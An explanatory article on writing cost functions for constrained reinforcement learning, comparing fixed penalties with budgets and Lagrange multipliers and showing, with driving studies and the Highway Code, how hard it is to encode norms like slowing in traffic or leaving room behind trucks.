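# Writing cost functions for reinforcement learning when the constraints are many and unwritten

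## What is a cost function, and why is it easy to write for a simple environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After every action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to maximize the total reward. Most tasks also have limits. A self-driving car, for example, should reach its destination soon without running red lights. One way to express such limits is a cost function, which produces a second number, separate from the reward. This number is zero while the agent keeps to the rules and positive when it breaks one. The agent obeys only the limits that somebody has put into the reward or the cost, so it matters whether people can write those limits as numbers.

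In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) claim that defining constraints is straightforward for simple environments but not for real ones, which often have several constraints at once, some of them implicit. Their two examples are that drivers slow down in heavy traffic and leave more space behind a truck. In the version published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2025, they softened the claim, calling the task "considerably harder" for real settings. The claim appears in the introduction of both versions as motivation for the research, and the experiments do not test it. The part about simple environments can be checked with some definitions and a small example.

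### The constrained Markov decision process

A state, $s$, describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action, $a$, is something the agent can do in that state. For a car, the state might include position, speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the actions are steering and accelerating. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it may be partly random. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is one run from beginning to end. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards along the way, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. The states, actions, reward function and discount factor, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, make up a Markov decision process.

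A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $C(s,a)$, which is never negative, and a budget $\alpha$, which is the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy earns on average, and $J_C(\pi)$ for its average total cost:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}C(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

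The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le\alpha .$$

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost does not exceed the budget. If there are several constraints, each has its own cost function and budget.

A constraint with a budget of zero is hard. Since costs cannot be negative, they average to zero only if the agent practically never incurs one. A constraint with a positive budget is soft, so the agent can enter some very costly states as long as it seldom does. A hard constraint requires "≤" in the formula, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Baert and colleagues use a strict "<", which no policy could satisfy with a budget of zero.

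Engineers also use "cost function" to mean the whole objective that a controller minimises. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), for instance, describes methods that add penalties for broken constraints to the cost function. In a CMDP, the cost function measures only broken constraints and is subject to a budget, while the reward covers everything the agent is trying to achieve.

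### Penalty and budget on a small grid

The older, simpler way to impose a rule, without a budget, is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks it. A small grid shows the difference.

Suppose the start and the goal lie four steps apart in the same row. A wall between them has a single gap, directly on the line from start to goal, and the cell in that gap is forbidden. The agent can also walk around the end of the wall by going two rows up, four cells across and two rows down. The direct route takes 4 steps and the detour takes 8. Every step earns a reward of −1, with no discounting, so a shorter route earns a higher total reward. The cost function fits in one line: $C=1$ if the agent enters the forbidden cell, and 0 otherwise.

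Let $p$ be the penalty for entering that cell. The direct route is worth $-4-p$ and the detour is worth $-8$, so the agent takes the detour only if $p$ is greater than 4. An engineer who sets the penalty to 5 gets the right behaviour. Then somebody extends the wall, so the agent has to climb eight rows to get around it and the detour takes 20 steps. With a penalty of 5, the direct route is worth $-9$ and the detour $-20$, so the agent walks through the forbidden cell. The penalty would now have to exceed 16, even though the rule hasn't changed. With a zero budget, the engineer has nothing to revise, because the direct route has a cost of 1 in either layout and so always exceeds the budget.

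The threshold is the reward the agent gives up by complying, which is 4 in one layout and 16 in the other. Optimisation theorists call it the shadow price of the constraint. An engineer who knew every shadow price could use penalties alone, but finding them more or less requires solving the constrained problem first.

A penalty of 1,000 works well on this grid. In larger problems the shape of the penalty matters, as *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, explains. A smooth penalty, such as the square of the violation, is almost zero for a tiny violation, and it generally enforces the constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. A penalty with a sharp corner can do so at a finite weight, under further conditions. Large weights also make the training signal noisier and can leave the agent overcautious.

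A budget of zero can be impossible to meet when the environment is random. In the gridworld that Baert and colleagues use, the environment sometimes ignores the agent's action and moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell. If the grid with the wall had such slips, two in a row could carry the agent from the starting cell into the gap, so every policy would have an expected cost above zero. The engineer would have to choose a small positive budget instead, such as 0.01, which allows an average of one visit to the gap per hundred runs.

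*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning and emphasizes this last point. A budget sets a level in the same units as the thing it limits, whereas a penalty weight sets only a rate of exchange, and the resulting level is unknown until training ends. In the paper's example, a neural network must have at least half of its parameters set to zero, and the search for the right penalty weight took seven training runs. The paper's argument about accountability also seems quite strong to me. An engineer who loosens a budget has visibly relaxed the rule, but one who lowers a penalty weight appears to be tuning a setting.

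### Raising the multiplier until the policy fits the budget

Stating a budget does not yet train an agent. The usual method brings the weight back in and lets the training procedure set it. The weight is now the multiplier, $\lambda$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[\,J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-\alpha)\,\big].$$

Training alternates between two moves. It improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, as if $\lambda$ were an ordinary penalty, and then it adjusts $\lambda$ by the amount by which the policy missed the budget:

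$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-\alpha)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. A policy over budget pushes $\lambda$ up, and a policy with budget to spare lets it fall. A fixed penalty, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, is the special case in which $\eta$ is zero and the weight never moves.

On the grid with the short wall, suppose the budget is 0, the step size is 1 and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0. The best policy is the direct route, which costs 1, so $\lambda$ rises to 1. The direct route is then worth −5, still better than the detour's −8, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. At 4 the two routes tie. At 5 the direct route is worth −9, so the agent switches to the detour, the cost drops to 0 and $\lambda$ stays at 5. With the long wall, the same procedure raises $\lambda$ to 17, and the engineer does not need to know either value in advance.

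A soft budget, which allows some violations, is harder to enforce with a penalty. Suppose that the agent may enter the forbidden cell in a quarter of its runs. The best policy takes the direct route one time in four, for an expected reward of −7. A fixed penalty can't single out that policy, because below 4 the agent always goes direct, above 4 it never does, and at exactly 4 every mixture is equally good. The multiplier rises by 0.75 after each direct run and falls by 0.25 after each detour, so it oscillates around 4, with one direct run for every three detours. The agent meets the budget on average, but no single round of training produces the right policy. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of oscillation to the multiplier's delayed response and adds a penalty that responds to violations immediately.

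Heating control offers a real counterpart to the two walls. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, controlled simulated buildings to keep every room within a comfortable temperature range while minimizing energy use and carbon emissions. (They call energy and carbon "costs", in the engineers' sense of the word.) In their main comparison, which involves no learning, a controller plans each step using a model of the building. Comfort is either a hard constraint or encouraged by a penalty for discomfort, and everything else stays the same. On 30 training scenarios, a penalty weight of 10,000 matched the constraint to within 0.2%. At 3,000 the loss of comfort was six times as large, and at 1,000 the controller had in effect stopped maintaining comfort.

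Chen and colleagues then tested the weight of 10,000 on 48 buildings they had not used to choose it. It scored 3.9% worse than the constraint on average and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, but made no difference in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. Only 6 of the 48 buildings did more than 1% worse. The shadow price varies with building and climate, just as it varied with the length of the wall. A weight of 100,000 matched the constraint everywhere, but a weight large enough to be safe everywhere is in effect a hard constraint.

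When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs as if comfort mattered much less, the penalty beat the constraint, by 28% at the extreme. The grid example shows why. If entering the forbidden cell does harm worth 10 steps, an agent should accept 4 extra steps to avoid it but refuse 16, and a penalty of 10 produces this behavior in both layouts. Penalties suit harms that can be traded against reward at a known rate. Few people would want a car to trade off a pedestrian's safety this way, and Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements.

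Chen and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning. The policy trained with a fixed penalty did not learn to keep rooms comfortable, even though the penalty's weight was about four times the shadow price they had estimated for the planning controller. A policy trained with a multiplier did learn this, given enough time. They did only two of these longer runs for each method, so the ranking is tentative, but a weight that should be large enough according to the shadow price can evidently be too small for a learning agent.

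### One-line costs in the standard test tasks

With a multiplier, the engineer doesn't have to choose a weight but still needs a cost function $C$. Baert and colleagues note that a person must specify this function by hand in both ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning. In the tasks researchers use to test their methods, this takes one line.

Many of those tasks come from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022). Its cost function returns 1 if the agent breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. The benchmark includes seven-by-seven grids with forbidden cells, five simulated robots, and a highway task built from recordings of German traffic. In the table, $x$ is the robot's position along a line.

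| Task | What earns reward | The cost is 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, a robot with two legs | Distance covered at each step, less a charge for effort | $x$ is below −3 |
| Ant, a robot with four legs | Distance from the start, plus a bonus for keeping its balance | $x$ is below −3 |
| Walker, a robot with two legs | Distance covered at each step, less a charge for effort | $x$ is below −3 |
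| Swimmer, a chain of three segments | Distance covered at each step, less a charge for effort | $x$ is above 0.5 |
| Biased pendulum, a pole on a cart | 0.1 a step on the right, rising to 1 on the left | $x$ is below −0.015 |
| Highway, speed | Reaching the destination | Speed is above 40 m/s |
| Highway, distance | Reaching the destination | The gap to another car is below 20 m |

The constraints are simple, but Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds so that an agent trained without the cost would cross them in pursuit of reward. The half-cheetah, the ant and the walker move more easily backwards than forwards, so the cost penalizes them for going too far back. The swimmer moves more easily forwards and is penalized for going too far ahead. The pendulum earns its full reward from −0.01 leftwards and incurs a cost from −0.015 leftwards, so it can earn the full reward without the cost only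 in a strip 0.005 wide.

These costs are easy to write because the simulator reports the robot's exact position, so the rule only has to compare a known number with a fixed one. It also helps that the rule ignores context, since the limit is −3 regardless of the robot's speed or what happened a moment before. By contrast, the safe gap between cars depends on context in the merging lane that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey. Cars can safely drive closer together in slow, dense traffic and good weather but need more room when traffic is fast and the weather is bad, so a single number for the gap would be wrong in one case or the other.

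Each robot has one constraint, so the engineer never has to decide which of two conflicting rules takes priority. There is also nobody else around to react to the robot. Even in the highway task, the other cars follow recorded trajectories, and presumably none of them brakes because the agent has cut in. On a real road, the gap between two cars depends on what both drivers do.

Finally, anybody can check whether the agent broke the rule. Test tasks need this property, because a researcher cannot score a method without knowing the right answer. Liu and colleagues say the exact constraints that human drivers follow are unknown, so they added their own and trained artificial experts to obey them. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method handles unwritten rules. Baert and colleagues, who used Liu and colleagues' benchmark, concede that its constraints are relatively simple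 and often concern only location.

The highway thresholds show how quickly a cost function stops being easy to write. Liu and colleagues first tried limits closer to ordinary driving advice. Speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s failed because many of the recordings begin with the car already above them, so the agent breaks the limit before it acts. This happened because the data come from roads without a speed limit, so it is weak evidence of how hard norms are to write. The distance limits are more informative. Drivers are commonly told to stay two seconds behind the car ahead, which is 60 m at the recordings' average speed of about 30 m/s. Liu and colleagues trained agents with minimum gaps of 40 and 60 m, and gave them the true cost function. The agents learned to keep the gap by frequently driving off the road, because staying on the road was part of the task but had no budget of its own. The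 benchmark settled on 20 m, which is two thirds of a second at that speed.

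## What would it take to write down slowing in heavy traffic and leaving room behind trucks?

Baert and colleagues describe each of their two norms in half a sentence and cite no source for either. They call such rules implicit. Here, an implicit norm is a rule that people follow but nobody has written down, or one that is written down without the numbers a machine needs. A cost function must produce a number for every state the car could be in, so an engineer who wants to include either norm must settle many questions that the half-sentence leaves open.

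### Heavy traffic and speed

The obvious first attempt copies the one-line costs of the test tasks. Let $\rho$ be the number of vehicles per kilometer of lane and $v$ the car's speed. The engineer picks a density that counts as heavy, $\rho_0$, and a speed that counts as slow enough, $v_0$:

$$C=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \rho>\rho_0 \text{ and } v>v_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Official texts give neither threshold. California's basic speed law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), forbids anyone to drive faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, the visibility, the traffic, and the surface and width of the road. Slowing down in heavy traffic is therefore a written legal duty in California, but the law sets no number for it. The British equivalent is rule 125 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers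 and riders*, under which drivers should also slow down for bends, at night, and around pedestrians, cyclists and horses. The formula above includes only one of these circumstances.

Even "heavy traffic" is awkward to measure. *Passenger Car Equivalents of Light Duty Trucks* (Cosgrove, 2011), a study of how much road space different vehicles take up, used recordings from cars with forward-looking radar. It counted traffic as dense when the radar detected an average of more than four other vehicles going the same way over three minutes. About 72% of the study's observations on Michigan highways fell in speed bands above 90 km/h, so an engineer who borrowed this seemingly reasonable definition and set $v_0$ at 80 km/h would penalize most of these drivers for ordinary driving.

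A better formula starts from the gap between vehicles. The time headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed, in seconds. If vehicles are $\ell$ meters long and there are $\rho$ of them per meter of lane, the average gap is $1/\rho-\ell$. A driver who wants a headway of at least $h$ seconds must therefore keep to

$$v\le\frac{1/\rho-\ell}{h}.$$

The speed limit now falls smoothly as traffic thickens, so the engineer no longer has to decide where heavy traffic begins. The table gives the limit for vehicles 4.5 m long at three headways: the Highway Code's two seconds for fast roads, the four seconds it recommends in the wet, and the 1.14 seconds that drivers in Cosgrove's sample averaged behind other cars.

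| Vehicles per km of lane | Limit at 2 s (dry) | Limit at 4 s (wet) | Limit at 1.14 s (as driven) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 112 km/h | 56 km/h | 196 km/h |
| 20 | 82 km/h | 41 km/h | 144 km/h |
| 40 | 37 km/h | 18 km/h | 65 km/h |

On this account, drivers slow in heavy traffic mostly because they are keeping their distance, and no separate norm is necessary. If drivers also became more cautious in traffic, their headways should lengthen as the road fills up. Brackstone, Waterson and McDonald (2009), in *Determinants of Following Headway in Congested Traffic*, looked for such an effect with six drivers on a motorway and an urban main road in the south of England. They hypothesized that drivers might either hang back because they expect sudden braking, or close up to stop others from cutting in. They concluded that traffic flow has little or no effect. Driver, speed and type of vehicle ahead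 together explained 68% of the variation in headway, and adding flow raised this only to 69%. But it rose to 77% when they let the effect of flow differ by speed and by driver. Flow therefore seems to matter, but not in the same way for everyone, which makes it a poor basis for a common rule. In Cosgrove's larger sample, each additional vehicle nearby was associated with a headway 0.02 seconds shorter at a given speed. Neither study provides evidence that drivers in general leave more time when traffic is heavy.

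The headway formula also has gaps. When a car drives in an empty lane beside a stationary queue, the density in its own lane is close to zero, so the formula allows any speed, although a careful driver slows down in case somebody pulls out. To cover this case, the cost needs to include the speed difference between lanes. It also needs a lower speed limit, since a car doing 40 km/h among others doing 90 creates a hazard. Prezi's *ca dmv permit*, an unofficial set of study notes for California's driving test, states that drivers must go slower in heavy traffic but may get a ticket if they block its normal movement. Penalizing both driving too fast and driving too slowly leaves a band of permitted speeds that shifts with the speed of the surrounding traffic.

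### The gap behind a truck

Following distance at least has an official number. Under rule 126 of the Highway Code, drivers should leave a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, at least double that on wet roads, and up to ten times as much on ice. At 100 km/h, these gaps are 56 m, 111 m and up to 556 m. The cost is 1 whenever the gap $d$ is less than $k\,h\,v$, where $v$ is the car's speed, $h$ is 2 seconds and $k$ depends on the road surface. The engineer still has to choose $k$ for a damp or lightly frosted road.

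Rule 126 also requires drivers never to get closer than the overall stopping distance. The official figures for 20 mph, reprinted by the learner-driver website Mock Theory Test, are 6 m while the driver reacts and another 6 m while braking. Reaction distance grows in proportion to speed and braking distance with its square, so the total at 100 km/h is roughly 19 + 58 = 77 m, or 2.8 seconds of travel. The two-second gap is longer than the stopping distance up to about 64 km/h and shorter above that. A human reader can treat one as the ideal and the other as a minimum, but a cost function needs a single threshold, and at 100 km/h the two distances differ by 21 m.

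Rule 126 includes a warning that large vehicles need more distance to stop and a four-second gap for their drivers in tunnels, but it sets no larger gap for the driver behind one. The extra room behind a truck still follows from the rule's opening requirement, to drive at a speed that lets you stop within the distance you can see to be clear. A driver can often see the road ahead through the windows of an ordinary car, but a truck blocks that view, so the driver can see only the gap to be clear. The gap should therefore be at least the full stopping distance, 77 m rather than 56 m.

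Braking ability points the other way. Trucks take longer to stop than cars, as California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* reminds drivers, and this gives the car behind more time. Suppose that the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the following driver reacts after $\tau$ seconds. If both vehicles brake equally well, the gap shrinks by $v\tau$, which is 19 m at 100 km/h with the official reaction time of about 0.67 seconds. If the leader can only manage a deceleration $b_L$ and the follower has a better one, $b_F$, the two are closest when their speeds match, and by then the gap has shrunk by

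$$\frac{b_L\,b_F\,\tau^2}{2\,(b_F-b_L)}.$$

If the truck brakes at 5 m/s² and the car at 6.7 m/s², the rate implied by the official figures, this distance is less than 5 m. An engineer who thought only about brakes would let the car follow a truck more closely than it follows another car. The calculation fails if the truck hits something the driver behind could not see and stops almost at once, because then the car does need the 77 m.

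The handbook gives another reason to stay back. A driver who cannot see the truck's side mirrors is invisible to the truck's driver. This can be turned into a formula too. Suppose the mirrors are a distance $L$ ahead of the truck's rear and stick out by $p$ beyond its side, and the following driver's eyes are a distance $q$ inward from the line of that side. The driver sees the mirror only if

$$d\ge\frac{q\,L}{p}.$$

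For a truck with $L=15$ m and $p=0.3$ m, and a driver with $q=0.9$ m, the gap has to be 45 m, regardless of speed. At 100 km/h that is 1.6 seconds, less than the ordinary two-second gap, but at 30 km/h it is 5.4 seconds, much more than drivers normally leave in town. The driver can also reduce the required gap to 30 m by moving 0.3 m sideways within the lane. An agent penalized for being invisible to the truck driver would probably discover this, and might drive close to the lane marking whenever it is behind a truck.

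Sight, brakes and mirrors thus give three gaps for the same truck, and each depends on different variables: the length of the truck, the car's position in its lane, the loads and brakes of both vehicles, and what is on the road ahead of the truck. The car cannot measure some of these. Even researchers who know how much depends on context tend to use a constant. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes human driving constraints as context-dependent and hard to specify, and learns some of them from recordings, but its minimum distance to the vehicle in front is fixed by hand at 10 m. At its top speed of 13.9 m/s, a car covers that distance in 0.7 seconds.

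### How much room drivers leave

An engineer who cannot derive the gap behind a truck from first principles might copy the gap that drivers leave. Several research groups have measured that gap, and their results fit poorly with the norm of leaving room behind trucks.

*The Effects of Lead-Vehicle Size on Driver Following Behavior* (Sayer, Mefford and Huang, 2003) found that drivers kept 39.6 m behind passenger cars but only 34.0 m behind light trucks (SUVs, vans and pickups), at about the same speeds. The researchers had expected drivers to leave more room behind the light trucks. They used recordings from volunteers who had driven an instrumented car in place of their own, and selected 1,698 moments when 70 drivers were steadily following another vehicle at 64 km/h or more, in daylight and dry weather. The sample excluded commercial trucks, so it doesn't directly test a norm about trucks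 in the usual sense. But the researchers defined a light truck as a vehicle that the driver of a car behind could not see through, and the blocked view is the main reason people give for leaving more room.

Brackstone and colleagues put trucks and vans in one category and found the same tendency. At speeds above 72 km/h, all six of their drivers left less time behind these vehicles than behind cars. The difference was small for two drivers and at least a quarter of a second for the other four. The researchers told the drivers to follow a particular white van on one run, and concede that such an instruction may make people follow more closely than they otherwise would.

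Cosgrove separated vehicle types that earlier studies had lumped together. Her 65 participants drove an instrumented car for four weeks without knowing that anyone would study their following distance, which is an advantage over the English experiment. After adjusting for speed, traffic and driver characteristics, she found that they left slightly more room behind heavy trucks and SUVs and slightly less behind pickups. She suggests that previous results disagreed because the mix of vehicles differed, since drivers would appear to follow light trucks more closely in a sample with many pickups than in one with many SUVs.

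In a simulator study, *Driver Behavior While Following Cars, Trucks, and Buses* (Yoo and Green, 1999), 16 people drove along a winding road behind various vehicles. They left about 10% more time behind a truck than behind a car, in line with the norm. But the headways were around five seconds, several times what people leave on real roads, and some older participants dropped back until the vehicle ahead was out of sight.

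| Study | Vehicle ahead | Headway compared with following a car |
|---|---|---|
| Sayer and colleagues | SUVs, vans and pickups | 0.19 s shorter |
| Brackstone and colleagues | Trucks and vans | 0.03 to 0.39 s shorter |
| Cosgrove | Heavy trucks | 0.15 s longer |
| Cosgrove | SUVs | 0.12 s longer |
| Cosgrove | Minivans | 0.06 s longer |
| Cosgrove | Pickups | 0.05 s shorter |
| Yoo and Green (simulator) | Trucks | 0.5 s longer |

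These measurements do not support the norm as people usually state it. On real roads, only Cosgrove found that drivers leave more room behind heavy trucks, and the extra room was about 3 m, based on fewer than 300 observations. That is far less than the 21 m implied by the sight argument at 100 km/h. Drivers may well believe they should hang back behind trucks, and some report that they do, but a cost function copied from their behavior would contain a very weak version of the rule or its opposite.

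The studies also disagree on why the size of the vehicle matters. Sayer and colleagues suggest that drivers who can see past the vehicle ahead keep a longer gap because they are tracking several vehicles, whereas those who can't see past it respond only to that vehicle. They add that drivers may expect larger vehicles to brake less sharply, but admit that the true reason is unknown. Cosgrove also explains her results by blocked sight, but she argues that drivers stay further back when they see less. SUVs and minivans often have tinted rear windows and a full-height body, while pickups often have neither. In a formula, a term for visibility would have opposite signs under these two explanations.

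The ordinary car makes a difference too, though a small one. *The Effect of Car Size on Headways in Freely Flowing Freeway Traffic* (1981) measured 20,500 vehicles on a Detroit freeway near capacity, and the average headway rose from 1.87 seconds behind small cars to 2.02 behind large ones. This is more than the extra length of the larger cars would account for. (The figures are not comparable with those in the table, since they include the length of a vehicle.)

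Headways vary more between drivers than they do with the presence of trucks. The six English drivers' average headways on the motorway ranged from 0.80 to 1.71 seconds. Four of the five who drove the urban route twice changed their headway by 0.18 to 0.27 seconds from one day to the other under nominally identical conditions, which is as large as most of the truck effects in the table. A cost function could encode the most cautious of these drivers, the average one or the boldest, but the engineer cannot determine from the data which of them is following the norm.

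Headway also depends on speed. For the same six drivers, the best simple fit was a headway of $1.03+4.31/v$ seconds, with $v$ in m/s, although it explained only 36% of the variation. Multiplying by $v$ gives the gap in meters, $1.03\,v+4.31$. Drivers therefore keep about one second of travel plus a fixed 4 m, roughly a car's length, even when crawling. A constant-headway rule leaves out that fixed distance, so at walking pace it would let the car almost touch the one in front.

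Nearly all these averages on real roads are below the recommended two seconds. They understate the typical gap, because they come from moments when one driver was closely following another, and Sayer and colleagues and Cosgrove could identify the vehicle ahead only up to about three seconds away. In free-flowing traffic, a quarter of drivers left less than two seconds, according to Department for Transport figures in GB News' *Drivers warned of little-known Highway Code rule 'enforced by police'*. Still, a large share of ordinary driving would violate a hard two-second constraint, and an agent that obeyed it would drive quite differently from the people around it.

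### Four ways for a norm to be implicit

"Implicit" covers several different difficulties, and an engineer would have to deal with each in a different way.

Some norms are unwritten. For example, British drivers sometimes flash their headlights to let another driver go first. This convention appears in the Highway Code only as a warning never to assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. An engineer has to learn what such a signal means from drivers, then decide what the car should do when the convention conflicts with the official advice.

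Other norms, like California's speed law, are written down as a standard without a number. People can use such a standard because they apply it to one case at a time. Courts follow the exact language of the Vehicle Code, according to California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* (2025), and a court deciding whether a speed was prudent already knows the weather, the road and what happened. An engineer writing a cost function has to decide in advance for every combination of circumstances. Distinguishing only three levels for each of the statute's five factors would mean choosing 243 speed limits. The legislators were under no pressure to choose any of them, and the latest amendment to the section listed in Justia's *CA Veh Code § 22350* (2024) dates from 1963.

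A norm can also be implicit because the people who follow it cannot state it. A study of 60 drivers for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, recorded when they looked away from the road while following another vehicle. They appeared to look away when the image of the vehicle ahead was not growing, whatever the distance. If the vehicle has width $w$ and the gap $d$ is closing at speed $u$, its image grows at a rate of about $wu/d^2$, which is zero whenever the two speeds match. Very few drivers could explain this rule. It is also not an especially safe rule, since it permits a long glance at the radio 10 m behind a truck, as long as the truck does not brake.

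Drivers' reports of their own following distance are similarly unreliable. National Highways, which runs England's motorways, attributes most tailgating to drivers who don't realize they are doing it. The men in Cosgrove's sample reported tailgating less often than the women did, yet they followed more closely. Across the whole sample, though, people who admitted to tailgating did leave shorter gaps, so the answers were somewhat informative. If an engineer asked drivers for their rule about trucks, they would probably say they leave more room, but inferring the gap from recordings, as some of the methods examined later do, might show that they leave less.

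Even if everybody could state the norm with exact numbers, it would still be hard to write down as a cost, because the right action can depend on how other drivers respond to it. For example, any following distance long enough to be safe is also long enough for another car to pull into.

### When another car takes the gap

Suppose the engineer settles on a three-second gap behind trucks and a cost for any gap under two seconds. At 100 km/h, three seconds is 83 m. If a car 4.5 m long moves into the middle of that gap, the agent has 39 m, or 1.4 seconds, in front of it and is in violation through no action of its own. It brakes to get the distance back, the gap opens again, and the next driver who wants to change lanes sees the same opportunity.

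The delay is small. Each time, the agent falls back by 44 m relative to the traffic and loses 1.6 seconds, so even 20 such episodes would make it only about half a minute late. The effect on the cost is more serious. If the agent slows by 5 km/h, it needs about 12 seconds to restore a two-second headway. In a simulation with ten steps per second and a cost of 1 for each step in violation, one lane change by another driver adds more than 110 to the cost. With a budget of zero, no policy that drives in such traffic is acceptable.

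Training will push the agent toward whatever lowers this cost, and one way to lower it is to leave a gap that fewer drivers will enter. Suppose the agent keeps exactly two seconds instead of three. A car that squeezes into the middle now leaves it 26 m, or 0.9 seconds, and the agent spends about 22 seconds in violation rather than 12. Each intrusion is almost twice as bad, so the shorter gap lowers the total cost only if other drivers enter it less than 54% as often as the longer one. How often they do surely varies with the city, the time of day and the length of the queue for the exit, so the same cost function can lead an agent to hang back in one place and crowd the truck in another. Brackstone and colleagues suspected that human drivers make this calculation too, but found no general tendency to follow more closely as traffic flow increased.

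The engineer could waive the penalty for a short gap for a while after another car moves in. But the cost $C(s,a)$ depends only on the current state and action, so the state would have to include how long ago the other car arrived and whether the agent helped cause the conflict. The engineer would also have to decide how quickly the agent should restore the gap. Braking hard would leave the car behind too close to the agent, while slowing gradually would keep the agent too close to the car ahead for longer. The two-second rule doesn't specify how quickly to restore the gap, because it describes a gap that already exists.

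Merging in slow traffic is the reverse case, because gaps may shrink, as in the highway merge that Liu and colleagues describe. The two-second rule already allows for some of this, since two seconds at 20 km/h is only 11 m. But a car can't merge into an 11 m gap unless some driver accepts less than two seconds. If it takes the middle, it leaves 3.3 m in front and behind, or 0.6 seconds. That headway would be reckless on a motorway at full speed, but it is how a queue gets through at the end of a closing lane. The Highway Code recommends merging in turn there, though only at very low speed. An agent that kept strictly to two seconds would have to stop and wait after every car it let in, and the next car in the closing lane would take the space while it waited.

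## How should many costs be combined when they conflict?

Drivers must meet many requirements, such as leaving a safe gap and letting other cars merge. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, put the number of requirements for assessing a driving decision at more than 200. Their source, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), is more tentative. The self-driving cars that Censi and colleagues were developing at nuTonomy used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs. Most pairs probably never conflict, but there are too many to settle one by one, so an engineer needs a general method.

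One conflict is enough to compare the methods. Suppose a van has broken down on a two-lane street with a solid line down the middle. The car behind it can wait 40 minutes for a tow truck or spend 6 seconds on the wrong side of the line to drive around it. Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, discuss almost the same case under French law. They say that nobody would blame a driver for crossing safely after a reasonable wait. They offer no survey, but few drivers would disagree. A good method should therefore get the car past the van without letting it cross the line just to save a few seconds.

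### Adding the costs up

The simplest method gives each cost a weight and adds the results. Let $D$ be the delay in seconds and $X$ the number of seconds the car spends across the line. The car picks the option with the lowest

$$D+wX,$$

where $w$ is the delay that the engineer would accept to avoid one second across the line. Waiting for the tow truck costs 2,400 and crossing costs $6w$, so the car crosses if $w$ is below 400. If the van is only making a delivery and will leave in two minutes, waiting costs 120, and the car crosses only if $w$ is below 20. Any weight between 20 and 400 makes the car wait for the delivery and drive around the breakdown. Nobody has to write this exception down, because a weighted sum takes the size of each cost into account.

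This becomes a problem when one of the costs is a collision. Suppose that $w$ is 100 and that the engineer counts a head-on collision as a million seconds of delay, or about 12 days. If the probability of a collision is $p$, the cost of crossing is $600+1{,}000{,}000\,p$. When the tow truck is 40 minutes away, the car accepts a collision risk of up to 0.18%, or one in 556. When the truck is four hours away, the car accepts up to 1.4%, or one in 72. The engineer can raise the cost of a collision, but the car will still accept a higher risk when the delay is longer.

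It is also unclear where the exchange rates between costs should come from. Legal penalties are one possible source. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which describes a simulation of vehicles that reason about British traffic law, gives the example of £100 and three penalty points for failing to comply with a traffic sign. Human drivers may weigh the fine against the time saved and the chance of getting caught. But a fine large enough to deter people need not match the harm the offence would cause, and a self-driving car has no driver to hold liable for the decision.

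Giving every rule the same weight is a poor way to combine conflicting costs because it treats minor and serious violations alike. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), the training reward scores each rule that applies as +1 if the car satisfies it and −1 if the car breaks it, then averages the scores. If five rules apply and the car breaks one, the average is 0.6, whether the car touches a lane marking or causes a crash. A separate penalty for departing from an expert driver's action may still distinguish the two.

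Engineers often choose penalty weights by trial and error. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested how quickly this becomes impractical as requirements are added. They trained a simulated video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and almost never running out of energy. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the marker requirement was the only one, every weight satisfied it. With two requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and also performed well at its task. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer search might have succeeded, since seven values per weight is a coarse grid, but each combination requires a complete training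 run.

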